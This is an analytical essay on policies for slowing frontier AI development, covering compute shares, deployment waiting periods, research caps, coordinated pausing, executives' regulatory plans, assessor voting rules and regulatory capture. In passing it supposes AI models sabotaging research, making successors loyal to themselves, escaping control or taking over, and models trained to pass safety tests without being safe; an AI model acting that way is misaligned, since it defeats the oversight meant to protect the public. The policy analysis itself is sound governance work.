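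The pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) fears the reverse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, and that a pause would drive investors away and bring on an "AI winter" that might be hard to end. A later jump and a collapse in investment are both possible, but under different conditions. Compute accumulates if companies keep earning money and buying chips, while investment collapses if they lose that income. A rule that lets companies keep serving customers makes a collapse less likely, but it also lets them buy the chips that would make a later jump larger.

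## What would be slowed, and by how much

AI companies improve their models with compute, which they use for experiments and training runs, and with the work of the people and AI agents who decide what to try. A slowdown has to reduce these inputs or make them less useful. Westover would limit the inputs now instead of only blocking individual models that look dangerous. Thieves can steal a company's research methods and misuse them even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Waiting until models are nearly dangerous also leaves little room for error if the slowdown works less well than expected.

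### Stopping all capability work

The bluntest rule the AI Futures Project proposes would make companies use all their compute for external inference. Customers would keep the models they have and companies would keep their income, but nobody could train a better model, and any chips customers did not need would sit idle. The group thinks the US government could order this with almost no preparation. Auditors would only have to confirm that the chips were serving customers, without judging the purpose of any research.

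The rule would also stop safety research that needs compute. That might not matter much for a few weeks, but a year without experiments on the most capable models would waste much of the time the pause was meant to provide. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety work if possible, although officials would then have to distinguish it from capability research. The project sees the full halt as a temporary measure until rules that allow training are ready.

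Developers could evade the rule through their customers. A customer could use a developer's model to write practice problems and solutions, keep the good ones and sell them to the developer as training data. The developer could also save customers' conversations and train on them. The group would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on anything they save from external inference.

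A pause can also apply to activities instead of compute. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) defends a pause in which a company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. Safety experiments could continue. The company would move the staff to alignment and product work, and would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. It would define the pause around its own teams, which is less disruptive than a definition that has to fit every company but lets it exempt whatever it most wants to keep doing.

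Stopping only the largest training runs, as the 2023 letter asked, would let most research continue. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay on the available policy tools, puts final training runs at about 10 percent of research compute, though that is one estimate for one company in one year. Much of the rest goes to experiments, including some that find ways to get the same abilities with less compute. If those experiments continue while large runs are paused, the first large run afterwards can bring a much bigger jump in abilities.

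### Reserving compute for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's second option splits compute into 70 percent for external inference, 25 percent for published safety research and 5 percent for capabilities. Because the safety research must be published, regulators do not have to define it. Most research will probably help with both safety and capabilities, and a regulator will rarely know enough to separate them. A company could still use its safety compute for capability research, but it would fund the work alone and share the results with its competitors. But companies will not want to use their best production code in experiments they have to publish, so the safety work may be less relevant to the models that matter. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it once the arrangement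 works. Auditors could approve exceptions, for example for code that would reveal a model's architecture.

If a company now uses 60 percent of its compute for capability research, close to the 64 percent in Larsen and Dean's example, the rule would leave it 5 percent. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The company would then have the equivalent of 10 percent, a sixth of what it had before.

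With a sixth of the compute, software progress would probably continue at between 17 and 45 percent of its former rate. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour stayed the same, progress would continue at (1/6)^0.45, or about 45 percent, of its former rate. But AI agents also need compute, and if they did all the work and the company cut their number to a sixth as well, progress would fall to a sixth, or about 17 percent. The figure would move towards 17 percent as AI took over more of the research, though the formula may not hold for such a large cut.

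A fixed share also loosens in absolute terms as companies buy more chips. If we again assume that the company's total compute doubles every year, its research would have as much compute after about two years and seven months as it had before the limit. The research would still have a sixth of the compute it would have had without the limit, but that amount would grow at the old rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models slower growth in compute and finds that halving this growth would also halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that is right, officials who wanted to slow long-run growth would have to keep tightening the share or limit the supply of chips. The result assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, which is what many supporters of pacing worry about most.

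Customers would gain from the minimum shares, at least at first. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, so a 70 percent minimum would nearly quadruple that amount. The company would have to find buyers for all that compute, perhaps by cutting prices.

It isn't obvious that customers should get so much compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used an economic model to compare taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety work more time but also delays better services. Taking it from customers doesn't change when capabilities arrive. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to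 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research.

This suggests that the AI Futures Project's split may trade some safety for revenue. However, Gan's model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it is little help in judging the value of a long slowdown. It also assumes that more compute for safety research reliably produces knowledge that lowers the risk, which is disputed.

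Companies might evade minimum shares by passing research off as customer service or safety work. In their November proposal, Larsen and Dean therefore cap capability research directly and count any work that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. This makes research harder to hide, but it discourages safety work that also improves capabilities. Larsen and Dean think robust auditing could limit measurement error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed the entire 5 percent allowance for capability research.

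### Keeping new models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project's third option restricts which AI models can help with AI research, without limiting compute. A model could be used for this research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train models of any size and sell them immediately.

The public would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which a model became capable enough to sabotage research or to make its successor loyal to itself. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to object to this rule than to a cut in compute, because if they are right, a nine-month-old model will be nearly as useful as a new one.

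Amodei's waiting period works the same way but is much shorter, at 60 to 90 days. Lifland quotes Amodei asking for a principled line between mundane uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, and full recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between the two figures to pressure from investors and competitors. That explanation is plausible, and Amodei gives the same pressure as his reason for wanting a law. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

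The effect of a wait depends on what researchers can do in the meantime. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days and researchers can do no useful work during the wait. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 50 percent, to 180 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 75 percent, to 210 days. Six generations would take about three to three and a half years instead of two.

But work does overlap, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model during a wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, or roughly two waits, because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Six waits with no overlap would add 360 days, so the 50 to 75 percent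 figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

Enforcing either version requires auditors to decide when a model is assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. Ideally, the project would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. The rule must also specify whether further training restarts the nine-month period. If further training doesn't restart it, a company could keep improving a model that had already completed the period.

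California's SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period, both starting in April 2027. The bill does not yet set the level of the cap or the length of the wait. The waiting period would run from the developer's last change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so further training would restart it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, found a serious gap in it (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Neither limit covers models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations. AI methods are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold can probably beat the older, larger ones that the waiting period would allow. Start-ups could also do AI research with a big developer's newest model, and the results might reach that developer.

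### What the models project

The AI Futures Project simulated both the minimum shares and the nine-month rule. For the shares, it assumed that the limits would begin when AI reached the Automated Coder milestone, and that companies would have the equivalent of 10 percent of their compute for capabilities, as in the example above. It compared the results with progress at full speed, using the median assumptions of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland. In the simulations, AI progressed faster under the nine-month rule than under the compute shares at lower levels of capability, and slower at higher levels.

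An example shows why the two rules affect different stages. Suppose that at full speed the first half of the transition would take 12 months and the second half would take two. A compute limit that made research three times slower throughout would add 24 months to the first half but only four to the second, so most of the delay would come when progress was already slower.

An age rule has little effect while models are improving slowly. If their usefulness for research doubles every 12 months, a nine-month-old model is still about 60 percent as useful as the newest one. If their usefulness doubles every three months, the old model is only an eighth as useful. The rule becomes stricter as AI progress speeds up, without anyone having to notice the change and vote to tighten it. This is a considerable advantage because AI progress is hard to measure as it happens.

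Several members of the group and two outside writers have since estimated particular delays:

| Restriction | What it delays | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | The fastest phase of AI progress | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
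| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. His results are close to Gould and Bostock's, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. If they are roughly right, the wait alone would not give researchers the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

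A restriction can also be a large competitive setback for a company but slow AI very little. Amodei called Anthropic's recent six-week delay to a large training run "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay may still have been worthwhile, since Anthropic used it to improve security.

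The AI Futures Project has not settled on one kind of limit. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, forum posters elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later. If one proved much easier to pass, they would accept that one.

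Tadepalli gives a reason to prefer the compute cap. METR estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share below half. If so, a rule that restricts only the use of AI would miss much of the cause. But Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from the company's incentives, so figures on its actual compute use would be better evidence.

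### Caps, taxes and release intervals

Minimum shares limit the proportion of compute that goes to research, but a government could instead limit the amount. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes an annual cap on each company's research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on the size of any single training run. The tax would start only above a certain amount, to spare small companies. A company whose safety case was approved could get a higher cap, which would give companies a strong incentive to do safety research.

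If officials cap research compute, they know how much companies can use but not what the limit will cost them. If they tax it instead, they know the price but have to guess how much companies will cut back. The essay recommends caps for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as losing control of an AI, and taxes for harms that grow gradually. A tax lets the most valuable research continue, but it slows research less as research grows more profitable, so it would have to keep rising.

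Companies could get around a cap by dividing their research among affiliates or labelling it as inference. The limit on single training runs would help, because a huge run is hard to pass off as something else. SB 27 would also let each developer choose how to measure its computing operations, and Lifland and colleagues expect some to choose the method that makes their research share look smallest. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) argues that nearly all of these limits, including waiting periods, fail if a company does the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

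A cap on each company may also do more to narrow the gap between companies than to slow the field. It holds back the leaders while smaller rivals catch up, partly by using research that the leaders publish. That could make the market more competitive, but it would also put more companies at the frontier, and each would need safety checks.

The same essay proposes a tax on deployment, mainly to slow job losses. The rate would rise with a model's capability, on the theory that more capable models replace workers while weaker ones tend to help them. The essay acknowledges that this theory may be wrong and that capability is hard to measure. Customers could also avoid the tax by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. And the tax would work against the minimum shares, which push compute towards customers, by making those customers more expensive to serve.

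The mildest proposal would limit only how often companies release new models. *It might be worth trying to coordinate a slowdown between AI labs* suggests a minimum interval between a company's frontier releases, which would grow by two weeks with each release up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Suppose a company now releases a model every four weeks, or 13 a year. With a 12-week ceiling, its next intervals would be 6, 8, 10, 12 and 12 weeks, so it would release five models in the first year.

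Outsiders could easily check compliance with a minimum interval between releases, because release dates are public, and no company would have to stop suddenly. But the limit would not apply to unreleased models. Companies could keep using their newest models to build better ones, and the gap between what they have and what the public knows about would widen. Each release would probably be a bigger step. A minimum interval would give society time to adapt to products and evaluators time to test them, but it would do little about AI that speeds up its own development.

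### Whether to stop instead

The modelled delays are far too short for people who want a halt. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, and the strongest option in the table would add about one. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h near a canyon in fog. After seeing the 14-day wait, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of recursive self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if none of them overlapped with anything else.

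Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. If he is right, a policy that takes a year to design and gains a few months could come too late. A halt is also easier to define than pacing. Leicht, who prefers pacing, concedes that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one.

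The main argument for slowing down rather than pausing is that extra time is more useful close to the dangerous level, in what *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the critical window. A slowdown that lasts through the window makes it longer. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens only delays it by six months, and the jump in progress afterwards may shorten it.

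AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that such a jump requires both that the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and that progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. Lifting the limit in stages avoids a sudden end. A years-long halt may also make it harder to catch up, because lower demand for AI chips would slow their improvement.

The essay on critical windows accepts that a complete pause would be right if the danger arrived suddenly instead of growing with capability, if no warning signs showed where it began, if safety work did not become much more productive near the dangerous level, or if preparation needed so much time that only a full stop could provide it. Christiano and Lifland seem to believe the last of these. There is some evidence for the lack of warning signs, since Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated. The case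 for pacing over a halt is strongest if researchers can still tell roughly how close they are to the dangerous level, which has become harder during 2026.

### The case against any limit

Some people oppose all restrictions. wolajacy, who fears that a pause would cause an AI winter, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best chance to build it. Amodei, who supports limits, also stresses that AI could improve medicine and reduce poverty. Delaying those benefits would leave people worse off.

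KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also thinks it very unlikely that people would stop AI development and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because they would not forget about such a valuable technology. This does not quite answer wolajacy, who worries that investors would lose confidence. But wolajacy also says that chips would keep improving after the investment was gone. Better chips would make it cheaper to start again, so even on that account a pause looks more like a long delay than a permanent loss.

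David Sacks's objection that rules with fixed costs favour the largest companies applies more to audits and risk assessments than to limits on research compute. SB 27's cap would cover only developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. His other objection, that China would catch up, is harder to dismiss. Parrack (2026) answers in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow down without China catching up because it has about nine times as much AI compute. That advantage would help only while the US companies kept the chips and could return them to research if China came close.

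## Who would decide

If the United States relied on its lead in compute to slow AI development, someone would have to judge when China had come close enough to justify speeding up again. Every stage of a slowdown depends on judgements like this. A decision right is the recognised power to make one of these judgements, and a framework has to assign five: the rights to propose, order, veto, extend and end a slowdown.

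The powers to propose, order, veto, extend and end a slowdown need not all belong to one body. Assessors who see test results every day are well placed to propose a slowdown, but they may know little about its drawbacks or how China would respond. An order binds people who disagree with it, so it should probably come from a body with legal authority. A veto protects its holder from rash orders, but each additional veto makes a needed slowdown easier to block. If a slowdown lapses by default, the power to extend it matters most; otherwise, the power to end it does.

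OpenAI's pledge to pause at its "critical" risk tier leaves all five powers with OpenAI. The company knows its models best and can stop within hours, but it also loses money by stopping and can rewrite the pledge. The other designs all move at least one power out of the company.

### Coordinated pausing

A detailed plan for sharing these powers among rival developers dates from September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that all frontier developers should pause certain work whenever one of them finds a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

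1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and release of similar models.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use.
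5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach a safety threshold.

The pause would also cover the publication of related research and access to similar models that customers already use. Participants could not release the weights of frontier models, because nobody can withdraw access to a downloaded copy. A third party would probably oversee the investigation. Before the pause ended, a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it had failed, and whoever judged the results would need some discretion.

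The 2023 open letter called for a single pause. Schuett said in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) that there might instead be many pauses or none, each lasting as long as the problem required.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the decision rights:

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who lets work resume |
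|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

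In the voluntary version, developers would publish their test results before release, and outsiders could press them to pause. Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three versions. A pausing agreement would add a contract and an independent arbitrator to settle disputes, but a developer could still break the contract and pay the penalty. The agreement might also violate competition law. In a variation, each developer could promise to pause as a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

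Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible. One organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone and could notify the other developers, so rivals would not have to talk to each other. It would also hold great power over companies that might lose billions of dollars in a pause. Alaga and Schuett want governments to eventually require pausing by law, because only that version involves a democratically legitimate body in the decision. Legislation takes time, though, and developers might lobby to weaken it.

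In the two middle versions, a failed test is enough to trigger a pause, so no official has to order one. Much of the power belongs to whoever chooses the tests and sets the pass mark. Alaga and Schuett leave open both the pass mark and the definition of a "similar" model. If every large language model counts as similar, one failure stops the whole industry, but if only models with the same design and training data count, most competitors can carry on. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they find "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but much of the disagreement is likely to be about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

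Alaga and Schuett acknowledge other weaknesses. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back competitors, and a lagging one might do so to catch up. Developers might train models to pass the tests without making them safe, or test one version and release another. Some tests are themselves risky because the evaluator tries to draw out dangerous behaviour. Safety research during the pause may also improve capabilities, and the scheme could give people a false sense of security. Schuett told Marketplace that the main obstacle was the lack of good, reliable tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest partial remedies, such as secret test questions and protection for whistleblowers, but say they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits.

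### The plans of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

By mid-July 2026 the heads of three leading developers had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to lead a body with international reach. All three limited their plans to the most powerful models. They disagreed about whether the government should have the final say.

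Hassabis modeled his proposed AI watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of entering the US market. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks. This is a weaker power than ordering a slowdown, at least while participation is voluntary.

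The leading developers would pay for the new body, according to Fortune (2026). Its board would include independent technical experts, people from the open-source community, and presumably representatives of the companies. Hassabis wants independent members to be in the majority, but their power would depend on the voting rule. Suppose five of nine members are independent and four come from the companies. Under simple majority rule, the independent members could order a slowdown by themselves. If the rules required two-thirds, they would need a sixth vote, so the four company members could block any slowdown by voting together.

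Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former government AI officials, write that within days the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The SEC would supervise the new body because, according to Fortune, no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

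Altman proposes a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. OpenAI's plan for the United States, published on 2 June, is much more cautious. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its own response.

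In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) says the evaluation works more like a well-funded team of government testers with a duty to disclose than like a gate. Khan thinks disclosure and later liability are adequate for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo. OpenAI's plan says that no single company should decide the pace of AI, yet if CAISI advised against a release, the company would still make the final decision.

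Amodei gives the government the most power in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency or licensed private evaluators would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

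In June this power covered only deployment, so it might not have applied to a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research. Amodei wrote then that AI might soon need stricter rules, like those suited to nuclear materials. The November proposal extends the government's power to training and internal use. VandeHei and Allen quote the reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

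| Plan | Who would test models | What would happen after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | The developer decides and publishes its response |
| Altman's forum | A US-led international body | The company or country could lose access to models and markets |
| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | At first the developer decides; later the model could not enter the US market |
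| Amodei, June | A government agency or licensed evaluators | The government can block or reverse release |
| Amodei, November | Independent auditors and embedded evaluators | The government can block training, internal use or release |

None of these plans is law. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by early December VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board would add another body.

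### When three assessors vote

A body with several assessors needs a voting rule, and the choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose three assessors review each new model independently. Each catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm about 10 percent of the safe ones.

If any one assessor can trigger a pause, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If the rule requires two of the three, the chance is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or 89.6 percent. If it requires all three, the chance is 0.8³, or 51.2 percent. The same formulas give the chance of a false alarm when 0.8 is replaced with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9.

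The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 reviews in which 50 of the models are dangerous:

| Votes needed to pause | Dangerous models caught | Safe models paused | Dangers missed in 1,000 reviews | Needless pauses in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.4 | 257 |
| Two | 89.6% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 27 |
| Three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 24.4 | 1 |

Requiring all assessors to agree before a pause would miss almost half the dangerous models. Letting any one assessor trigger a pause would catch about five more of them than majority rule, but it would also cause about 230 more needless pauses, or 48 for each extra dangerous model caught. That may be justified if a pause lasts a few days and a miss could be catastrophic, but not if each pause lasts a year.

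A framework could combine both rules by letting any one assessor start a short hold but requiring a majority to extend it. Companies would then face many brief interruptions but few long ones. This would improve on majority rule alone only if the assessors learned something during the hold. If they repeat their first votes, 10.4 percent of the dangerous models are still released when the hold ends.

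The same trade-off applies to ending a pause. If all three assessors have to agree that a model is safe, they will clear only 0.8 percent of dangerous models, but they will also refuse to clear 27.1 percent of safe ones. A pause that begins easily and needs a unanimous vote to end could therefore last much longer than intended.

Adding more assessors doesn't solve the problem if any one of them can still stop the work. Alaga and Schuett consider an arrangement in which developers may hire different auditors and a failed test from any auditor triggers a pause. If five independent auditors each wrongly failed 10 percent of safe models, about 41 percent of safe models would fail at least one audit.

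### Shared information and shared pressure

The figures assume that the assessors make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. The assessors may use the same tests, see only what the company shows them, or come from the same few organisations. In the extreme case, where all three always reach the same verdict, they perform no better than one assessor, catching 80 percent of dangers with a 10 percent false alarm rate under any voting rule.

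Suppose, more realistically, that the assessors share a single verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest. Majority rule would then catch 84.8 percent of the dangerous models, down from 89.6 percent with full independence, and false alarms would more than double, to 6.4 percent. If any one assessor could trigger a pause, they would catch 89.6 percent, down from 99.2 percent.

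Sharing information can also improve assessors' judgement. An assessor who finds a hidden log of a model's misbehaviour should tell the others. But assessors may defer to the most confident person before they have formed their own view. They can reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit of sharing by recording their own verdicts first, then exchanging evidence and voting again. The record would also show later whether anyone had changed their vote without a new reason.

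Pressure does more damage because it usually pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose all three assessors depend on the companies for future work, and this dependence lowers each one's chance of reporting a real danger from 80 to 60 percent. Even if their errors remain independent, majority rule would catch only 64.8 percent of dangers, and unanimity 21.6 percent. Letting any one assessor trigger a pause would still catch 93.6 percent. If a framework can't protect its assessors from pressure, there is good reason to let any one of them start at least a short pause.

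### Defaults, proof and appeals

A default rule settles what happens when nobody decides in time. Under OpenAI's June plan, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI had the staff to evaluate only two, the other three could be released without a finished evaluation. The rule protects companies from a slow agency, but it weakens oversight most when the agency is busiest, which may also be when AI is advancing fastest.

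Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. This seems better, provided the law limits the number of extensions and pauses the time limit while a developer withholds information. More money would also help, but Khan expects a shortage of skilled people rather than compute. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with the companies' salaries.

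The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. Amodei's June essay describes it in two ways. In one passage, the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that the developer has to show that its model is safe. In another, the government can block a model after determining that it presents unacceptable risks, which suggests that the government has to show danger. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer could release the model under the second rule but not under the first. Current tests are so unreliable that many results will be inconclusive, so a law would have to specify who bears the burden.

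The burden of proof could also rise as a slowdown continues. A government might need only reasonable suspicion for a two-week hold, but stronger evidence to extend it for months. Companies would know how long a weak case could stop them, and officials would have to use the time to gather evidence. This works only if officials can finish useful tests within the first hold. If the tests take three months, a two-week limit will end most holds before the results are in.

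A company should be able to appeal a decision to hold its model. Under Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement, an expert arbitrator could hear the appeal, while an appeal against a regulator's decision would go to the courts. The hold should normally stay in place during the appeal, because a released model may do harm that no later ruling can reverse. The law then has to set a short deadline for the ruling to limit the company's losses from the delay. It would also be useful to let an assessor demand a second review when a regulator dismisses a warning, because otherwise only companies could challenge decisions, and they would always argue for going faster.

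### Capture by the companies

Axios gives some support to David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process requires, while start-ups would find the process much harder.

The usual reply is that the rules would exempt small firms. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's legislative proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and are large businesses, for example with more than $500 million in AI revenue. Lawfare notes, however, that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the work of complying. A start-up would also lose the exemption if it grew past the threshold. Khan compares the tests and audits to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and points out that their effect depends on who pays. A government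 could pay for a company's first evaluation, or charge developers in proportion to revenue. Either would address much of Sacks's objection while keeping the safety rules.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not police itself. He thinks the companies will control the people who are supposed to supervise them, and he objects in particular to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. He says that evaluators paid like Anthropic's staff would be funded by people with a stake in the company, while evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to that between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that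 bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR is not meaningfully independent and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The point about authority is strong, at least for a voluntary arrangement, but METR's lack of independence is less clear. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, for example over how much the company's AI progress had sped up, so an evaluator can evidently be candid without the power to stop the company.

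Karpf goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants to leave regulation to the industry. The September essay that Karpf criticises already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. In November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported Amodei's warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. But a law doesn't prevent regulatory capture if the companies write its technical content. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers. Khan warns that whoever defines that benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and that this influence could outlast the law.

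The companies will inevitably have some influence, because most of the experts work for them or used to. Khan would have the public body write the final version of each test, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. The government could also do the testing itself, which Khan thinks may be quicker and more independent than creating a private auditing industry for about five developers. Evaluators could face a waiting period before moving to a company.

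Sacks and Karpf both warn of capture, but Sacks opposes Amodei's rules, while Karpf wants the government to enforce rules that the companies did not design. A framework could both lower compliance costs for small firms, which would address part of Sacks's concern, and publicly fund evaluators, which would address part of Karpf's.

### Abuse by the government

The AI Futures Project worries that a government could punish a company it disliked, and this concern applies to any power to stop work. An administration might also demand favours in return for approval. The concern applies whichever party is in office. From January, Democrats will control both houses of Congress while Donald Trump remains president, and any power that Congress creates will pass to later administrations. Amodei also warns in the June essay that giving the state too much power is "the road to tyranny".

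Amodei would therefore limit the blocking power to the four named risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This limit would stop an official from blocking a model because of its political answers, but not from exaggerating a cyber risk as a pretext. Published reasons and court appeals would make a pretext harder to sustain. Khan notes that US administrative law already requires agencies to consult the public on binding rules and to explain changes. Another protection would be to let only independent assessors propose a block, so that the government could not act until they had found a danger.

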